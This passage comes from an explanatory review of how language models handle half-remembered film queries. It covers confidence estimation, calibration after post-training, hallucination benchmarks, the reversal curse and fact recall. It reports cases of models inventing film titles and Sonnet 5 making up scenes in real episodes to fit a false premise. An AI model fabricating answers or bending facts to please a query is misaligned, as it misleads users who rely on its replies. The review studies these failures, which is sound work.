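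Reading every reply fixed the worst of this in the *Seinfeld* experiment, but Claude models did most of the reading, and shubhamg spot-checked it. Fable 5 read the largest share and also has the cleanest record in the results, which is a conflict of interest even if its judgements were fair. A recheck of one batch confirmed all 90 verdicts.

The evidence has other limits. The source is a personal blog, the main effect depends on one question, all the systematic data come from one company's models, and most conditions had between 5 and 36 tries. The blogger published the predictions before collecting data, but never ran the planned comparison with eight facts that have no tempting rival. Several cells of the main table date from after the first publication.

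### Typos, vagueness and hedges in other studies

Larger studies also find that wording matters, though they use ordinary questions and tasks, not half-remembered queries. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using simulated versions of the typos people make on keyboards. Typos lowered scores, most of all on mathematics problems. The smallest Gemma model lost about 10% of its score and the largest about 4%.

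*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly when they were cleanly typed. Typos still caused errors, again fewer in larger models. This seems to conflict with the finding that messy wording didn't change the answers about the five facts. But those five were chosen for being well known, and a model can answer a question correctly without having a strong memory of the fact.

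Rewording a question can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that two small models had got wrong and varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. For 62–64% of the errors, at least one variation produced the right answer, though for a typical one of these questions only about 13% to 17% of 30 rewordings worked. These errors look like recall failures. For another 36% of the errors, the models neither gave the right answer nor admitted doubt under any variation. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions allowed "I don't know".

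Vagueness may matter more than spelling for half-remembered queries. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, put 369,837 questions to GPT-4o, each in six rewordings, and sorted them by how many of the six answers were false. The odds of falling in a worse group were 2.4 times as high for questions that lacked specificity, but only 1.06 times as high for questions with a presupposition. These are correlations, and vague questions may be harder for other reasons. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) offers stronger evidence of cause and effect because it compares paired questions, one of which lacks the thing it refers to. Five open models responded to the incomplete questions with a request for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they gave answers that were less accurate than those to the complete questions, with no more hedging.

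The user's own hedges have a less obvious effect. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models statements of the form "I vaguely remember that X" and asked "Do I vaguely remember that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. The models got it right 50 percentage points less often when X was false, because many of them checked the fact instead of answering the question. The gap was only 28 points with "I believe", so vagueness may invite correction, but hedging can't be the whole explanation because the gap was 49 points with "I am certain".

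### True and false premises

Most models lean towards agreement, so Opus 4.8's habit of contradicting a true premise is unusual. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on about 13,000 claims, using five strengths of wording that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming the claim. As the wording grew stronger, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning rose from 80% to 91% on true claims and fell from 84% to 59% on false ones. Stronger wording made the model agree more whether or not the user was right, which fits Sonnet 4.6's behaviour. Wording that only suggested the claim was true, which is closer to how a searcher writes, changed both figures by only four or five points. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) likewise found that three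 Chinese models kept a correct answer more often when the user's stated belief was correct.

Opus 4.8 goes the other way, the blogger guesses, because developers trained the Claude models not to flatter users, which also gave them a reflex to correct people. The *Seinfeld* data can't test this, but research on other models shows that such a side effect is possible. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a simulated user offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong, adding "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting the user accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between resisting unsupported pressure and accepting real evidence.

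The same trade-off appears when a system checks the user's premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that methods which catch more false premises also reject more true ones. Gemini 3 Flash, judging statements about cancer from memory, rejected 93 of 100 false premises but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. In a sample of 100 real chat questions, about 13% had a false premise, and at that rate the best method was simply to answer the question. Half-remembered queries may contain errors more often than that, in which case some checking could help.

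### When no real film fits every detail

For the query about the costumed pair on a bicycle, *Another Fine Mess* has the wrong animal, the wrong pursuers and a soundtrack, while *Duck Soup* apparently lacks the costume. A model that accepts only a film matching every detail has to reject both.

A model can instead treat a detail as misremembered and consider which mistake a person most likely made. Suppose someone who saw *Another Fine Mess* would call the animal a horse or mule half the time, and would compare the film to Chaplin one time in five. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Someone who saw *Duck Soup* might mention Chaplin half the time but imagine a costume perhaps one time in 100, so the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If both films were equally likely beforehand, *Another Fine Mess* is now 20 times as likely as *Duck Soup*, although it contradicts more of the description.

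There may also be a forgotten film that matches everything and that the model cannot name. If it was a tenth as likely beforehand and half its viewers would describe it this way, that gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the three chances come to about 65%, 3% and 32%. The model should name *Another Fine Mess* if the penalty for a wrong title is 1, but abstain if the penalty is 3, because the break-even confidence is then 75%. These inputs are all made up, but the method shows why one wrong detail shouldn't rule out a film.

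A model could also invent a film, such as *The Mule on the Tandem*, that fits the whole description but cannot be the target. Or it could misdescribe a real film to make it fit, by naming *Another Fine Mess* and claiming that the costume is a horse.

Researchers have measured parts of this, mostly on other tasks. The *Seinfeld* experiment shows that a model can correct a wrong detail about a work it recalls well, but often misses the mistake when its recall is weak. The question named the work, however, so the model didn't have to find it. The experiment also recorded abstentions, though on a query whose premise was true. It also found clear cases of bending, in which Sonnet 5 moved the *Melrose Place* plot into other real episodes, such as "The Bizarro Jerry" and "The Chicken Roaster", and made up scenes to match.

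None of these experiments changes one detail of a half-remembered query and counts how often the model allows for that detail being wrong, abstains or invents a title. The idea that a misremembered detail makes invention more likely is therefore a conjecture. It is plausible because a false detail can rule out the real film that would otherwise have fitted best, while the model can always make up a film that fits.

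## How well a model's confidence predicts whether its title is right

A model can name *The Mule on the Tandem* as fluently as *Another Fine Mess*, so a searcher can infer little from the wording of a reply about whether the title is right. The model's confidence would help if it were reliably higher for right titles than for wrong ones. Researchers measure confidence in four main ways, which they have tested almost entirely on short factual questions rather than half-remembered queries.

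| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | The query and the model's title | A percentage that the model writes | A few extra words or a second message |
| Token probabilities | The title, or a true-or-false question about it | A probability computed from the model's output | Very little, if the provider reveals the probabilities |
| Sampling | The same query, many times | The share of answers that agree | Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer, plus the comparisons |
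| Probe | Numbers from inside the model | A probability from a small trained classifier | Access to the model's internals and many marked answers, then very little per query |

### Asking the model for a number

When a user asks a chatbot how likely its title is to be right, the chatbot generates a percentage the same way it generates other text, and nothing forces that percentage to match how often such titles are right. Terven and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that stated confidence is often too high and that some ways of asking for it help more than others. Terven and colleagues also cite evidence that training can make the percentages more useful.

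A model might not act on its stated confidence. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer trivia questions only if their chance of being right was above a given threshold, and separately asked them to estimate that chance. The models answered only about six percentage points more often when their estimate was above the threshold than when it was below. A searcher therefore can't assume that a model that names a title would also report high confidence in it.

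### Reading token probabilities

A model writes a title one token at a time and computes a probability for each token. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would write exactly that title. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because they have more factors to multiply, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is a kind of average probability per token.

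The geometric mean of the token probabilities can mislead with titles, because the model is often unsure only of the first word. Suppose a model gives the first word of a title a 30% chance and each later word nearly 100%, as it might for the word after "Another Fine". If each word is one token, the model has about a 30% chance of writing the title, however long it is. But the geometric mean is about 55% for a two-word title, 67% for three words and 79% for five. A system that used this average as its measure of confidence would therefore favour long titles.

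Another method shows the model its own title and asks whether it is right, then compares the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". Researchers call the result P(True). The raw value is usually badly calibrated, so Terven and colleagues adjust it with a formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*αz* + *β*))

Here *z* is the model's raw score for "True", before conversion to a probability, minus its raw score for "False". A program fits *α* and *β* to a batch of answers already marked right or wrong. The adjustment changes the percentages but normally keeps the titles in the same order.

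P(True) may have an advantage for half-remembered queries. A model that can't produce the title *Another Fine Mess* from the costume and the bicycle may still recall the plot when given the title, and can then compare it with the description. But the model judges each title separately, so if two films fit equally well, it may give each of them 80%, even though they can't both be the target. Anyone using the method should ask the model whether this is the film the searcher has in mind, rather than whether it fits the description, and check that the percentages for rival titles don't add up to more than 100%.

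Moon also tried P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it gives one. To compare the two signals with the models' own decisions, Moon used each signal to reject as many answers as the model had withheld. Per 100 abstentions, the models withheld about seven more correct answers than P(True) would have and about six fewer than P(IK). The difference from P(IK) could be due to chance, and both comparisons changed with the grader. Still, the results suggest that seeing a specific answer helps a model judge it.

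### Sampling several answers and comparing their meaning

Suppose a model answers the same query ten times and names film X six times, Y three times and Z once. The simplest confidence for X is its share of the answers, 60%. Entropy measures how spread out all the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If ten answers split into shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their entropy is about 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 3.3 bits if all ten differed.

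The count goes wrong if the answers use different names for the same film. Say X is the first Harry Potter film, and three of its six answers call it *Philosopher's Stone* while the other three call it *Sorcerer's Stone*. A program that compares spelling counts four films, with three, three, three and one answers. X drops to 30%, level with Y, and entropy rises to 1.9 bits, although the model's answers haven't changed. Token probabilities have the same weakness, since a model may split its probability between the two names before it writes a word.

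Grouping the answers by meaning before counting them restores X to 60%. The entropy across these groups is called semantic entropy. A second model usually does the grouping, and it can also put different answers in the same group. If four answers mean Laurel and Hardy's *Duck Soup* and three mean the Marx Brothers', a program that compares only titles counts seven votes for one film. Asking for the year with each title prevents this.

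Even when the grouping is right, ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that names X six times in ten could have a long-run rate of about 26% to 88%. That rate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most likely words. If X, Y and Z had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1 and each title were a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise X to 78% without adding any information about the film.

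Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not how often that answer is right. In the *Seinfeld* experiment, Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong name almost every time at a given reasoning setting, so ten samples would have agreed almost perfectly on an error. Terven and colleagues explain that semantic entropy is meant to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and can miss consistent ones.

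Such mistakes may be common among a model's most confident answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, took wrong answers that models had given with an average token probability of at least 95% and sampled each question ten more times. In 68% of cases, the model kept producing the same wrong name. They also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one) of 0.78 for models trained only to predict text, but 0.51 for models trained to follow instructions, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

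The 68% is not very surprising, because answers with such high token probabilities are bound to recur often. It doesn't mean that two thirds of all wrong answers are stable. Disagreement between samples is therefore still a good reason to doubt an answer, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### Training a probe on internal states

As a model processes a query, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. To train one, researchers record the activations for many questions, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict those marks. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the total to a probability that the answer is right.

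A model's activations may contain signs of an error that its final answer doesn't show. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which activations often separated true statements from false ones, but their own experiment was less encouraging. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts each layer's activations into the word the model would output if it stopped there. In the near-certain wrong answers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, the wrong word had almost no lead until about the last 15% of the layers, where its lead grew sharply. Near-certain right answers emerged just as late, so the timing didn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

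This doesn't rule out a successful probe. The logit lens shows only which words score highest at a layer, while a trained probe can use any pattern in the activations, including ones unrelated to the next word.

A probe can also score well by learning to recognise famous films instead of right answers. This may happen if most of its training questions about famous films have right answers. The probe would then give high confidence to a wrong title when the model can't place an obscure comedy and offers a well-known one instead. To check for this, a tester could see whether the probe still separates right titles from wrong ones when the films are similarly popular. Most people who use a commercial chatbot can't use a probe, because the provider doesn't reveal the model's activations.

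### How post-training shifts confidence

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it in several further stages, called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Huang and colleagues tested five open models on 22,267 trivia questions before and after post-training. After it, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

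The rise in near-certain wrong answers alone overstates the problem, because the number of near-certain right answers also rose, by 1.7 to 3.6 times. By the reported counts, 96–97% of answers given a probability of 95% or more were right before post-training, about as expected, and 74–89% were right afterwards. Calibration error across all answers rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40.

In a separate comparison of three models by Huang and colleagues, the chat format that post-trained models normally use accounted for most of the increase in near-certain errors in two models and about half in the third. Removing the format cut these errors from 637 to 108 in a Llama model and from 924 to 378 in a Qwen model, while the versions without post-training made 18 and 92. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models themselves, but their counts don't support this conclusion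 well.

Moon found a similar drift within post-training, in four related families of open models. Preference tuning trains a model towards answers that people or other models rated better. After this stage, the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about nine percentage points higher than after the previous stage.

The training method also affects when confidence is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first imitated a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), the second received a reward for each right final answer (reinforcement learning), and the third wrote its own attempts and learned from the probabilities a stronger model assigned to the tokens in them (on-policy distillation).

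The confidence score measures how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens over the rest. It can rank problems or solutions, but it isn't a probability. The AUROC column shows how well confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. The other two columns show accuracy when the model solved each problem many times and took the most common answer, either from all its solutions or from the most confident tenth.

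| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to start out more confident on problems it later failed, but its confidence at the end helped identify correct solutions. After distillation, confidence was most useful at the beginning, and by the end wrong solutions could have higher confidence than correct ones. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was most useful partway through, for abandoning attempts that were going badly.

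The evidence comes from one small model and four mathematics tests, two of which have only 30 problems each. Naming a film also depends more on memory than solving an equation does. But a reasoning model may work through the era, the genre and the cast before it gives a title, so its confidence may not be equally informative throughout that reasoning.

Some of the damage post-training does to calibration is repairable. Moon cites an earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that a post-trained model looked badly calibrated until they adjusted a single temperature. Adjusting the temperature works when a model is too sure of everything, but it can't help when wrong titles have higher confidence than right ones, because it leaves their order unchanged.

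### Current models on AA-Omniscience

Few of these methods have public results for the strongest current models. What does exist is a large test of whether they answer or abstain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* in 2025 from 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The questions are short, difficult and have one exact answer. Models work closed-book, with an instruction to answer only if they are confident, and another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is

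100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The test's score runs from −100 to 100, and answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained every time would have come fourth. The test also reports a hallucination rate, whose denominator includes incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

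Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy. In late October, hallucination rates on this version were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All three are among the most capable models, so general ability doesn't determine how readily a model guesses.

A model with a low rate can also have lower accuracy, because a cautious model withholds some answers that would have been right. The next table combines the rates with the index scores and accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm reports some of these numbers, and the others are calculated from those.

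| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers on that leaderboard, but also more than four times as many incorrect ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon had the lowest rate of all but didn't reach the top three on the index, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the newest accuracy ranking, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

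Which of these models is best for a searcher depends on how much harm a wrong title does. Opus gave about seven more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 13 more incorrect ones. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, Opus scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about half a point. At that penalty, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above roughly a third. If the same pattern held for films, a searcher who can easily reject a wrong film might reasonably prefer Opus.

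A model can be more cautious without being less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was no less accurate. Both figures predate version 1.1, so they can't be compared directly with the October rates.

Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same day. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, so the two companies are evidently measuring different things.

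AA-Omniscience also doesn't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each model decides once per question whether to answer, which gives a single point on its risk-coverage curve. Opus could match Carbon by withholding its least certain answers, but only if those tend to be the wrong ones, and the published rates don't show whether they do.

### What half-remembered queries have shown so far

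The files from Bogers and colleagues' project, which biirrr documents, contain both Gemini's confidence in each title and the answer that the searcher confirmed, which is enough to check whether titles with higher confidence are more often right. One could also compare stated confidence with agreement across the repeated runs, though with three runs at most, agreement can take only a few values.

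The abstract of *Exploring the Zero-Shot Known-Item Retrieval Capabilities of LLMs* reports findings on accuracy and fabrication but not on confidence, and the documentation describes no analysis of the confidence field. Analyzing it would give a first calibration figure for half-remembered queries with little work, though the result would apply only to an old Gemini model and to solved requests.

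A different approach is to predict from the query alone whether anyone can answer it. Fröbe, Schmidt and Hagen tried this on r/tipofmytongue in *A Large-Scale Dataset for Known-Item Question Performance Prediction* (2023), measuring difficulty by the time until somebody posted the answer. They tested seven standard predictors, all based on word statistics such as how rare the query's words are in a reference collection.

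None of them reliably predicted solving time. Across five sets of 100 questions (films, music, books, games and a general sample), the 35 rank correlations between prediction and solving time ranged from −0.21 to 0.16, and only three were significant at about the 5% level.

Two of their examples suggest that this is because distinctive words don't help if nobody reading the thread has seen the work being described. One searcher remembered a single scene, in which a young woman crashes a car and lies about having been the passenger, and somebody named *Poison Ivy* 53 seconds later. Another was looking for a video clip and named both the musician Thom Yorke and the album *In Rainbows*, but waited three days for an answer.

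Fröbe and colleagues found that simple properties of a question's wording are poor predictors of how long people take to solve it, but this doesn't rule out predicting whether a model will succeed. Their word statistics came from a collection of news articles, where the words that distinguish one film from another may not stand out. Solving time also depends on who is reading the forum. The average was under four hours in 2017 and nearly 25 in 2021, although the forum solved a slightly larger share of questions in 2021. A model's chance of success doesn't depend on who is online, and a signal such as P(IK) draws on what the model has stored, which word statistics can't do.

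### How far results on short questions carry over

Confidence scores adjusted on one set of short questions often fail on another, so they may also fail on half-remembered queries. Moon adjusted P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, then used it on PopQA, a set about people, places and works of varying fame. At a break-even confidence of 75%, the adjusted score did worse than simply telling the models they could reply "I abstain", which led them to abstain on most questions. Terven and colleagues' separately trained checker did better than adjusted P(True) on new TriviaQA questions, but on NQ-Open, which uses questions people typed into Google, it scored below a model that always abstains.

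Half-remembered queries differ from TriviaQA more than either of those sets does. In Fröbe and colleagues' collection, posts average about 82 words after the title, and posts about books average about 118. Part of the description may be false, and several items may fit the rest. Short factual questions don't train a model to distinguish the target from other titles that fit. Any confidence percentage would therefore need recalibrating on half-remembered queries with confirmed answers.

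Agreement among samples can also mislead when the searcher misremembers a detail, because the model generates every sample from the same description. If the searcher's mistake about the horse points to the wrong film, all ten samples can name that film, and their agreement then reflects the shared clue instead of knowledge. A better test might be to delete one detail at a time and see whether the title changes. A title that the model gives only when the horse is mentioned deserves less confidence than one it gives either way. Nobody appears to have tried this test on half-remembered queries.

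Some of the findings probably apply to searches for a title. Huang and colleagues found that the errors models made with near certainty were concentrated on less popular subjects, and people often half remember obscure things. Overconfidence after post-training is also likely to extend to titles, since it appeared in every model pair they tested. The hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience are a weaker guide because it includes an instruction to abstain when unsure, which few searchers would think to add. A model with a low rate there may still guess freely when someone asks for the name of a film.

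## Why a model names a title it does not know

A model that gives a wrong title for the bicycle query may never have stored the plot of *Another Fine Mess*. It may have stored the plot but been unable to get from it to the title. Or its internal state may have carried signs that it couldn't answer, but it answered anyway. Researchers have studied all three explanations, nearly always with short factual questions. Hardly any of these experiments test whether a model can name something from a description.

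### Facts that the training text mentions only once

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, is enough to produce false statements, even if the text contains none. Their argument goes through an easier task. Suppose a program mixes true pairings of a film scene and a title with an equal number of random false ones, and the model has to sort them. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because one can accept every pairing to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly by this method must also write badly:

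error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid responses, *E* is the number of plausible wrong ones and *δ* measures miscalibration. If a model sorts 10% of the pairings wrongly and the other two terms are negligible, at least 20% of the pairings it writes will be false.

A model can easily learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones where there is a pattern, as with spelling. A person's name gives no hint of their birthday, so a model whose training data lacks the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. When they asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Llama model each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT gave the credible-sounding "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

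For arbitrary facts like these, they prove a more specific bound. Imagine that the training text consists of 10 million questions, each describing a film scene, with the title as the answer. Famous scenes come up thousands of times, but 2 million of the questions concern a scene from an obscure film that appears nowhere else in the text. The share of questions that appear exactly once, *s*, is then 20%, and with at least 99% probability

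error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training questions, and *E* is now the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. If *E* is 1,000, the bound is 0.200 − 0.002 − 0.042 = 0.156, minus *δ*. A well-calibrated model would therefore give a wrong title for at least about 16% of new questions from the same source. With only 10,000 training questions, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be negative, so it would not imply any minimum error rate.

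The errors come from facts the model has never read. It may remember perfectly well the facts it has read once, but the share of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how many it has never read. Kalai and colleagues take this estimate from earlier work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fifth of the questions so far have each come up only once, roughly a fifth of future questions will be new. A model choosing among about 1,000 titles will almost always answer those new questions wrong.

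The theorem assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Film titles only partly meet this condition, because a description narrows the genre and era. The theorem also assumes that new questions resemble the training questions, but a searcher's misspelt post may look nothing like a plot summary. Kalai and colleagues list such mismatches as a separate cause of error.

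The remaining condition is a weak form of calibration. For the set of responses that each have a probability above 1/*E* under the model, *δ* is the difference between the set's total probability under the model and its total probability in the text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because otherwise the model could fit the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its *δ* would be close to 1 if questions in the text are nearly always followed by answers, so pretraining leads the model to answer too.

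The theorem therefore doesn't make wrong titles inevitable in a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers can move a model toward this behavior after pretraining, although grading that rewards guessing works against them. The calibrated model in the example isn't overconfident, since it correctly gives each of 1,000 titles a probability of about 0.1%. The falsehood appears only because writing a reply means picking one title, and the reply doesn't mention how uncertain that pick is.

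Invented references fit this account less well than one might expect. Authors and publishers list their titles in many places to get them noticed, so Kalai and colleagues accept that few titles should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. For films, there may be another explanation. Several catalogues list even an obscure comedy, but perhaps only one review mentions the costume and the bicycle. A half-remembered query depends on the link from the scene to the title, and that link would then be poorly documented even though the title is well documented.

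### Learning from title to description

Encyclopedia articles on *Another Fine Mess* usually give the title before the plot, but a user who half-remembers it describes the plot and asks for the title. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so an ordinary article trains the model to produce the plot from the title and not the title from the plot.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the resulting failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for fictitious celebrities, then paired them at random so that no model could have seen the pairs before. One set of training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another put the description first. After training on one order, a model given the second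 half of a sentence was no more likely to produce the correct first half than a random alternative.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few things to come up very often and most things rarely, which leaves many facts with too few mentions to appear in both orders. They propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. With the same amount of computation, this did far better than ordinary training on questions that ask for a fact in reverse order.

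Researchers still disagree about what causes the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) lists explanations based on uneven model weights, on how models recall facts and on tangled representations of concepts, then reports removing the curse by changing only the training data. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training methods and found that models succeeded only when training made them predict the first-named thing. Even those models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact they could use both ways.

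If that holds for large models, text that gives the description before the title, such as quiz questions and solved forum threads, is what helps with half-remembered queries. Threads in the training data may therefore teach models to go from description to title, as well as leaking individual answers. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Some half-remembered queries are not true reversals. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. *Another Fine Mess* contains a bicycle, but "the film that contains a bicycle" could be any of hundreds. If a model can't name the film from the bicycle alone, the cause is the weak clue, not the reversal curse. The reversal curse is a reasonable explanation only when the details together identify one film.

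### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that a strong model that fails in reverse has usually learned the link but fails to use it, although the original experiment might suggest that it never learned the link. They tested 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

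They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the source text up to the point where the answer appears, then having it continue the sentence or answer a question about it. They tested whether it could recall the fact without that text by asking four short questions, two forwards (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). A model had eight attempts at each question and passed it if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

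GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. Failures were more common on reverse questions and on little-known subjects, both of which are typical of half-remembered queries. The table gives recall rates for facts that the model had stored. "Popular" and "rare" are the top and bottom fifth of subjects by Wikipedia page views.

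| Model and type of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, forward | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-5, reverse | 74% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular subject | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare subject | 63% | 83% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts about rare subjects and 99.5% of those about popular ones. Obscurity therefore had little effect on what the model had stored, though it greatly affected what the model could recall. The smallest Gemma 3 model, by contrast, failed to store 85% of the facts, so when a model like that can't produce a fact, it usually never learned it.

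Recognition was much easier than recall. When the right answer appeared among four options, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and fail only to produce the answer. That goes a little far, because a model can test each option with the forward question or eliminate the implausible ones. Either method would give the right choice even if the model hadn't stored the link from the club to the band. Still, a model that can't produce the film title *Another Fine Mess* may well pick it out of a short list.

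The researchers believe reasoning helped for a similar reason. In models designed to reason before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. These questions don't require step-by-step deduction, so reasoning seems to help mainly by bringing up related material until the model recalls the answer. For a film query, the model might go through comedy duos of the period before settling on a title.

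These results may not show the true size of the problem. The researchers counted a fact as recalled only if the model passed all four questions, so a model that answered perfectly forwards but failed in reverse counted as a failure. The facts come from Wikipedia, and the researchers removed any question with more than one possible answer, but real searches aren't filtered this way. The wording made no detectable difference, but both wordings were clean and accurate, so this doesn't contradict the *Seinfeld* experiment, in which messy queries caused errors.

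The study's graders set aside replies that were only partly right, couldn't be verified or didn't attempt an answer, and together these made up less than 5% of replies. So when recall failed, the models nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. The prompt asked for a concise answer and nothing else, which must have encouraged this.

### The first token of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at the first token of the answer to find where a model goes wrong when it has stored the right title. In their method, First-Token Cueing, they start the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For *Another Fine Mess*, the reply would begin with "Another".

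They tried this on 16 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, using three sets of ordinary factual questions in English. The main results leave out one-token answers, because for those the cue would be the whole answer. The single token corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model. The next table shows five of the models.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Right answers the cue spoiled |
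|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5,936 of 12,253 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Except in the three weakest models, the share of errors corrected stays between 40% and 50% regardless of model size. Larger models make fewer errors, but a similar fraction of their errors depends on the first token.

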